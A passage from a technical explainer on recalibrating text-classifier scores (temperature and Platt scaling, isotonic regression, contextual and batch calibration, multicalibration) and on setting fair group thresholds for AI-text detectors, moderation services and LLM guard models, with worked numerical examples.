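Smirnov reduced the share of formal essays wrongly flagged from 68 to 42 percent by training with labelled formal essays, still at a threshold that caught 90 percent of new AI text. Using labelled texts only from English learners raised the rate for formal essays to 72 percent. An aggressive fairness penalty reduced the formal-essay rate to 14 percent but raised the learners' rate to 80 percent. A developer who measures only the group being corrected for would miss the increase in the other group.

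#### Thresholds that use more than the score

*MoSEs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate threshold for each text from its length, repetitiveness, predictability and meaning. Across four datasets, replacing a single threshold per dataset with these thresholds raised average accuracy from 79.6 to 88.5 percent for a RoBERTa detector and from 85.6 to 94.1 percent for Fast-DetectGPT.

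Such a threshold can change the order in which texts are flagged, so it can correct mistakes that a group threshold leaves in place. It does this by acting as a second classifier, rising when the meaning of a text suggests that a person wrote it, whatever the detector's score. The gains therefore do not show that thresholds based on style alone would help. Wu and colleagues also did not compare error rates between groups, so the method may be more accurate without being fairer.

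### Moving the cutoff of moderation services

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai. They compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups, such as men and women. For Perspective, Google and Clarifai, a comment counted as unsafe if its score for any kind of harm reached 0.5.

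Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold of at least 0.7, so Achara and Chhabra also tried that value. It brought Perspective closer to statistical parity but moved Google's service further away. The two-language example shows how one change can have both effects:

| Common threshold | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
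| 0.4 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| 0.6 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The gap between groups disappears when a classifier flags every comment or none. Raising the threshold therefore tends to widen the gap in a service that flags most comments and narrow it in one that flags few. This may have happened here, because Google's service flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did.

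The number of categories may explain some of that difference. Google's service scores 16 categories, some of which may have little to do with safety, while Perspective scores six. If each category independently had a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold, a comment would be flagged 56 percent of the time with 16 categories and 26 percent with six. Real categories overlap, so the actual effect would be smaller.

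At a threshold of 0.5, Google's service came closest to parity, with results similar to those of a baseline that labels comments at random. Indiscriminate flagging can also produce parity, so parity alone doesn't show that moderation is even-handed. The audit's measures also don't use the comments' true labels, so they can't show whether the higher threshold reduced wrongful flags or merely missed more abuse.

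Thresholds that equalise one attribute at a time may fail for comments that mention two. With OpenAI's service, the gap by ethnicity was 0.051 among comments that mentioned only ethnicity and 0.104 among those that also mentioned gender. The gap by gender fell from 0.074 to 0.035 when comments also mentioned ethnicity. A developer could define groups by combinations of attributes, but each group would then have fewer labelled texts for fitting a threshold.

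## How to repair scores before correcting for fairness

Recalibration can often turn badly scaled scores into usable probabilities without retraining the classifier. It fits a function that converts the raw scores to better-calibrated ones, using labelled texts held out from training. The common methods differ in how many labels they need and in how they affect the ranking of the texts, which matters if the developer will then set a separate threshold for each group.

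### Four recalibration methods

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds z by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid σ:

q = σ(z / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled sample. For the stretched scores in the two-language example, this T is 5, which restores the calibrated scores exactly and lowers the log loss in language A from 1.09 to 0.50.

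With a limited sample, the developer can only estimate T. For 100 labelled posts from A, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.6 to 8.2, and for 1,000 posts from about 4.4 to 5.7. Even a poor estimate helps. For posts with a stretched score of 0.99998, where the true share is 0.9, a T of 3.6 would give a score of 0.95 and a T of 8.2 would give 0.79.

*Platt scaling* adds an intercept:

q = σ(az + b)

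This is the same regression that measures how far scores have been stretched, but here it corrects them. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. The intercept b helps when scores are too high or too low on average, which temperature scaling cannot fix. A negative a would reverse the order of the texts and would suggest that the software is using the probability of the wrong class. John Platt, who devised the method for an older type of classifier, also recommended softening the labels. With 31 positives in the sample, each positive counts as 32/33 instead of 1, which stops the slope from growing without limit if the scores separate the two classes perfectly.

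*Histogram binning* sorts the labelled texts into bins by score and gives every text in a bin the bin's share of positives. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, choosing both the edges and the heights of the steps to minimise the squared error. It starts with one step per score and merges neighbouring steps wherever the higher-scoring one has the lower share of positives.

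| Method | What the labelled texts determine | Effect on order, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number, T | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers, a and b | None if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | Every step's edges and height | Never reverses it, but creates ties |
| Histogram binning | One share per bin | Creates ties and can reverse it between bins |

The last two methods can erase differences between saturated scores. Ten bins of equal width put the stretched scores 0.00002 and 0.001 in the same bin, so 400 posts in A all get 0.15, although half have a true probability of 0.1 and half 0.2. Isotonic regression gives exactly 0 to every text in the sample that scores below the lowest-scoring positive, and exactly 1 to every text that scores above the highest-scoring negative. It can therefore create new ties at both ends of the range, where saturation had already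 crowded the texts together.

Binning's one advantage is that it can correct a wrong order. In the earlier case where abuse is rarer among A's posts at 0.9 than among those at 0.6, binning gives the posts at 0.6 a score of 0.60 and those at 0.9 a score of 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 then passes the posts that the classifier had rated most likely to be abusive. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the two scores, so it gives all 400 posts a score of 0.525.

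When there are more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how texts rank by their score for one class. It doesn't change each text's most probable class, so, as Guo and colleagues note, it doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose one text has logits of 2, 0 and 0, and another has logits of 2, 1.3 and −5. Their scores for the first class are 0.79 and 0.67. At a temperature of 5, the scores become 0.43 and 0.47, so the second text now ranks higher. A developer who sets group thresholds on one category of a multi-class classifier should therefore fit them after temperature scaling.

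Guo and colleagues compared the methods on four text classifiers. The table gives three of them, with the ECE of the confidence in percent.

| Texts | Labelled texts for recalibration | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 20 categories | 2,259 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 872 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Reuters news, 8 categories | 1,097 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

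No method was best in every case, and all three slightly worsened the classifier that was already well calibrated. This favours temperature or Platt scaling for fairness corrections, because isotonic regression and binning create ties and offer no consistent gain on text to offset them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* mentions that a developer can also choose T to minimise the ECE. Log loss is the safer target because it doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

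### Why recalibration cannot undo a tie

These methods all compute the new score from the old one alone, so two texts with the same old score get the same new score. In the example with tied scores, perfect recalibration replaces 0 and 1 with 0.233 and 0.75 for language A, and with 0.173 and 0.72 for language B. The ECE falls to 0 in both languages, but the ranking and the choice of thresholds are as poor as before, so a developer who checks only the calibration error would wrongly think the problem was solved.

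To restore the order of tied scores, the developer needs another source. The easiest is the classifier's own log-odds, if the software can store them before the sigmoid and before any rounding. If a service returns only probabilities but reports both classes, the smaller probability may still show the order. For example, a post with probabilities of 1.0000 for "abusive" and 0.000003 for "harmless" has log-odds of about ln(1/0.000003) = 12.7. When low-precision arithmetic has caused the ties, the developer has to rerun at least the last steps of the computation in a higher-precision format.

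When a language model states its confidence as a number, the probabilities of the label words usually offer a finer score. Sun and colleagues could read these probabilities for only two of their nine models, because the services for the other seven did not provide them. In those two models, 65 to 94 percent of the texts had a confidence above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals merges many values. Dividing the log-odds by a fitted temperature between 1.9 and 6.8 before rounding spread the scores out. With a fixed set of 200 thresholds, this raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could decide automatically at a 5 percent error rate from 0–5 percent to 63–75 percent. The ranking of the cases did not change, so a developer who could set exact thresholds would have gained nothing.

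Combining several queries takes more computation, but it adds information, which random noise does not. Adding noise to stated confidences split the ties but left the share of cases decided automatically unchanged in 17 of 18 tests. However, the new information can be misleading. Combining ten rewordings of the prompt raised the area under the precision-recall curve for the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.80 to 0.95 on one task and lowered it from 0.94 to 0.79 on another. The developer therefore has to check on labelled texts that the combined scores rank cases better than the original scores, because a ranking with fewer ties isn't necessarily more accurate.

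### Offsets estimated without labels

Two methods with "calibration" in their names instead correct a language model's bias toward one answer. They need no labelled texts beyond any examples in the prompt.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews in its prompt and asked it to classify another. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54 to 93 percent. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of the reviews negative. Such biases mostly shifted all the scores in one direction. With one prompt, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94 percent.

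*Contextual calibration* estimates the shift by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". Zhao and colleagues assume that an unbiased model would give each label the same probability. They therefore divide each label's probability by the one it received for the empty input. With two labels this amounts to an offset:

new log-odds = z − z₀

where z₀ is the log-odds for the empty input. In one example the model gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent chance of being positive, so z₀ is 0.48, and subtracting it has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.618. Zhao and colleagues state that this goal is distinct from matching confidence to accuracy. They use the word as one would for zeroing a set of scales.

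The empty input may not be neutral, though. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure on a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts match, and the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Using random words instead of "N/A" also failed on this task.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose *batch calibration*, which uses the average score m over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. With two labels, its probability form subtracts ln(m / (1 − m)) from each text's log-odds, so a text counts as positive when its score is above the batch average. This is the offset for a change of base rate from m to 50 percent. It gives the right probabilities if half the texts really are positive and only the prompt's bias has moved the average away from 0.5.

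In moderation, abusive and harmless posts are seldom equally common. Suppose that 2 percent of posts are abusive and the scores are perfectly calibrated. The average score is then 0.02, and batch calibration adds 3.89 to the log-odds. This raises a score of 0.1 to 0.84, although nine in ten posts that originally scored 0.1 are harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier then flags every post with above-average risk.

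Running batch calibration separately for each group also, in effect, sets a separate threshold for each group, even if the developer didn't intend it. On the calibrated scores in the two-language example, it would give A a threshold of 0.44 and B a threshold of 0.31. These thresholds shrink the gap in true positive rates from 10.1 points to 2.8, but only because of where the scores happen to lie, since the method doesn't use error rates.

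### What happened with guard models

Guard models are language models that judge whether a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, is safe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The models are now old, but the study is still useful because the researchers tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the same moderation tasks. Several models, including Llama-Guard and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with more than 90 percent confidence.

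The table shows the average ECE of the confidence, in percent, over seven datasets of user requests.

| Guard model | Before | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Temperature scaling did so little partly because Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and used it for all the others. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 percent on XSTest, but its average ECE on the other six datasets fell only from 29.8 to 29.1 percent. A temperature fitted on one collection of texts may thus be nearly useless on another, so Guo and colleagues' assumption that both come from the same distribution matters in practice.

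Contextual calibration treats a higher score for one label on an empty input as bias, but that score can be correct. WildGuard gave a blank request a 99.5 percent chance of being safe, and a blank request is safe. Removing this supposed bias adds 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe", which raises a 1 percent probability of "unsafe" to 67 percent. On two datasets of harmful requests, where flagging everything is right, the ECE fell from 4.4 to 0.2 percent and from 6.3 to 0.1 percent. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also includes many harmless texts, it rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent.

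Batch calibration failed on the same two harmful datasets for the opposite reason. It assumes a balanced batch, so it pulled the scores down, and WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4 to 25.2 percent on one dataset and from 6.3 to 30.6 percent on the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that such differences in the mix of labels caused its weak results.

For classifying responses, temperature scaling was usually the better choice. It lowered Llama-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 22.7 to 19.4 percent. But MD-Judge was the best calibrated model on this task, and temperature scaling raised its average ECE from 11.4 to 14.5 percent, while contextual calibration raised it to 33.3 percent.

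### Calibrated text classification in late 2026

Newer work avoids the mismatch between datasets by using labelled examples already in the prompt. The model's predictions for those examples show how overconfident it is on the task. In October 2026, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* introduced CalibFormer, a small network that uses these predictions to estimate the probability that the model's next answer is right. Its inputs include the model's two highest probabilities for each example and whether the previous answer was correct. The network was trained with three language models on ten tasks and tested on four other models and other tasks.

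With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, CalibFormer reduced the average ECE of Phi-4-mini from 25.7 to 7.2 percent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2 to 4.5 percent. Temperature scaling, fitted on the same few examples, reduced Phi-4-mini's average to 9.1 percent. On a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, it reduced ECE from 46.5 to 8.1 percent, slightly better than CalibFormer's 9.3 percent. Contextual calibration, which subtracts an estimate of the prompt's bias, raised the average ECE to 27.8 percent.

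The same experiments show that isotonic regression needs many labels. With 5 to 15 examples per prompt, it reduced ECE from 18.1 to 11.1 percent, averaged over three models, while CalibFormer reduced it to 5.4 percent.

CalibFormer estimates how likely the model's label is to be correct, then adjusts the score to match by finding a separate temperature for each text. This can change the order of two texts when they are ranked by score, so thresholds fitted on the raw scores no longer apply. With two labels, no temperature can push the higher probability below 0.5, so the method keeps the model's label even when it estimates that the label is probably wrong.

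Developers can also recalibrate a classifier before releasing it. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, describes open models that answer yes/no, choice and rating questions about a document and give a probability for every option. After training, Jothi fitted a separate temperature for each question type. For the smallest model, these were 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, respectively. The larger models' scores are the probabilities they assign to the option letters, rather than numbers they are prompted to state.

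Jothi then measured what share of decisions a system could make automatically, starting with the most confident, while staying at least 95 percent correct. The share was 76 percent for the smallest Beveridge model and zero for five general language models, which stated their probabilities as numbers. Ties explain the zeros better than calibration, which is Jothi's explanation. The test accepts or rejects tied answers together. Each general model gave its highest confidence to between 23 and 67 percent of its answers, and fewer than 95 percent of those were correct, so none could be accepted. Recalibrating the stated probabilities would not have broken these ties.

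The fitted temperatures did not work well on every kind of text. On customer support messages, which were outside its training data, a larger Beveridge model gave 98.8 percent of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, but only 88.3 percent of those were right. On another test, the smallest model was underconfident. It gave only 14 percent of its answers a confidence above 0.8, and 97 percent of those were right.

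### Recalibrating each group

Fitting one map for all groups can leave large errors in each group. In the earlier example, a score of 0.6 is right for both languages together, but 70 percent of posts with that score are abusive in A and 47 percent in B. A pooled map leaves the score at 0.6, while separate maps change it to 0.70 in A and 0.47 in B.

Increasing maps preserve the order of scores within each group, so fitted group thresholds still work. But they change how scores compare between groups, which matters if the developer uses a common threshold. At 0.5, the classifier now passes B's 150 posts. B's true positive rate falls from 55 to 31 percent while A's stays at 70, so recalibration widens the gap from 14 points to 39.

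Recalibrating by group can also narrow the gap. Suppose instead that the error is among the posts scored 0.4, where 65 of the 200 posts in A and 55 of the 100 in B are abusive. The pooled share is again equal to the score, at 0.4. Separate maps raise B's posts to 0.55, the classifier flags them, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 2. Recalibrating by group made the scores more accurate in both cases, so it is worth doing for its own sake, but someone still has to decide what the error rates should be.

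Fitting a separate calibration map for each group requires enough labels in every group. With only 100 labelled posts in a language, a single temperature is about all you can fit reliably. If the groups' slopes look alike, a compromise is to share one slope across groups and fit a separate intercept for each.

### Multicalibration

Scores can be calibrated for a large group and still be miscalibrated for smaller groups within it, as can happen when a bank scores applicants only by their neighbourhood.

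Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore require calibration in many groups at once, which may overlap. A score is multicalibrated for a family of groups if, for every group S in the family and every score v,

|v − share of positives among members of S with score v| ≤ α

apart from a small fraction of each group. The family can contain every group that some simple rule can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes. The method for achieving this repeatedly looks for a group and a score level where the two numbers differ too much, and shifts those scores towards the observed share. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such corrections can start from any existing classifier and need not increase its squared error.

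Multicalibration can separate tied texts because it uses more than the score. Suppose that 100 of the 750 posts tied at 0 in B contain a certain slur, and that 60 of those 100 are abusive. If posts with the slur are one of the groups, their scores move to 0.60, and the scores of the other 650, of which 70 are abusive, move to 0.11. At a threshold of 0.5, B's true positive rate then rises from 58 to 77 percent, with 40 more false alarms. Flagging tied posts at random raised the rate to only 68 percent and added 150 false alarms.

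This method requires labelled data. The simplest bound in the paper on the number of examples grows with 1/(α⁶γ⁶), where α is the error tolerance and γ is the share of the population in the smallest group. With both at 0.1, that term is 10¹², and the bound also includes a factor for the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this bound, and worst-case bounds usually overstate what is needed, but small groups and tight tolerances still require many labelled examples.

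Multicalibration does not equalise error rates and was not designed to. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calibrates the scores first and imposes the fairness requirement afterwards. This keeps the information in the scores, so a developer who later wants a looser fairness limit or a different criterion can start again from them. The second step needs only unlabelled texts.

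It also handles overlapping groups, such as those defined by language and by gender. With ten yes/no attributes there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a separate threshold for each would need far too many labels. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the best rule needs only one number λ per group. To limit differences in false positive rates, it flags a text when its score exceeds

(1 + Λ) / (2 + Λ), where Λ = Σ λ_g × (g(x) − β_g)

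Here g(x) is 1 if the text belongs to group g and 0 if not, and β_g is the group's share of all negatives. If 2 + Λ is negative, the rule reverses. When every λ is zero, the threshold is 0.5. In the two-language example, A has 44.8 percent of the harmless posts. Setting A's λ to 0.5 and B's to 0 gives A a threshold of 0.56 and B a threshold of 0.44. If a text belongs to several groups, their contributions add up.

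The accuracy guarantee is loose. If the multicalibration error is α, the error rate can exceed that of the best fair model in the chosen comparison class by up to 5α + 4√α. An α of 0.01 allows an excess of 45 percentage points, and reducing that to about 4 requires an α of 0.0001. The method did better than this in one test on Pennsylvania census data, even though the scores came from ordinary decision trees without multicalibration. The largest fairness violation was 0.0098, under the limit of 0.01, and the error rate was 19.9 percent. This experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on saturated text scores.

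### The order of work

Each repair changes the input of the next one, so the sequence matters:

1. Count the distinct scores and the largest ties in each group. If a threshold might fall inside a large tie, recover the log-odds or get a finer score before doing anything else.
2. Fit the recalibration map on one labelled sample, by group where there are enough labels.
3. Keep the map fixed and fit the group thresholds on a second sample.
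4. Measure the true and false positive rates on a third sample, with confidence intervals.
5. Repeat the checks when the model, the prompt or the mix of texts changes.

The samples have to be separate because every fit adapts to noise in its own data. A flexible map such as isotonic regression can look almost perfect on the texts used to fit it but do worse on new ones, and thresholds chosen on the fitting texts have the same problem. Sun and colleagues split 1,000 examples into 525 for learning how to combine the queries, 175 for fitting the temperature and 300 for testing.

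When labels are scarce, splitting them into more samples makes the estimates less precise. If a developer has 300 labelled posts in B, about 93 are abusive. Three equal samples leave 31 abusive posts for fitting the threshold, and the resulting true positive rate has a standard error of 8.4 points. Skipping recalibration and splitting the labels in two reduces this to 6.8. This is often the better use of a small sample, because fitting group thresholds requires only the ranking of texts by score. Recalibration is worth the labels when someone will use the scores as probabilities, for example to set a threshold based on the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error or to estimate error rates on unlabelled texts.

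Some signs of drift show up without labels. If the average calibrated score rises from 0.31 to 0.40, either abuse has become more common or the scores have become inflated, and the developer needs new labels to tell which. If the developer then fits a new map, the old thresholds will fall at different raw scores. A threshold of 0.35 on the recalibrated scores corresponds to raw log-odds of −3.1 at T = 5 but −2.5 at T = 4, so lowering the temperature from 5 to 4 would raise the raw cutoff even if the threshold stayed at 0.35.

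The developer should add the fairness offset last and keep it out of the stored score, because it reflects a decision about how to treat the group and adds no evidence about any post. Adding 0.62 to the log-odds of B's posts makes their scores sum to 408, although only 310 of the posts are abusive. Anyone who mistakes the adjusted scores for probabilities may also recalibrate them and undo the correction by accident. Platt scaling by group would fit an intercept of −0.62 for B, cancelling the offset.
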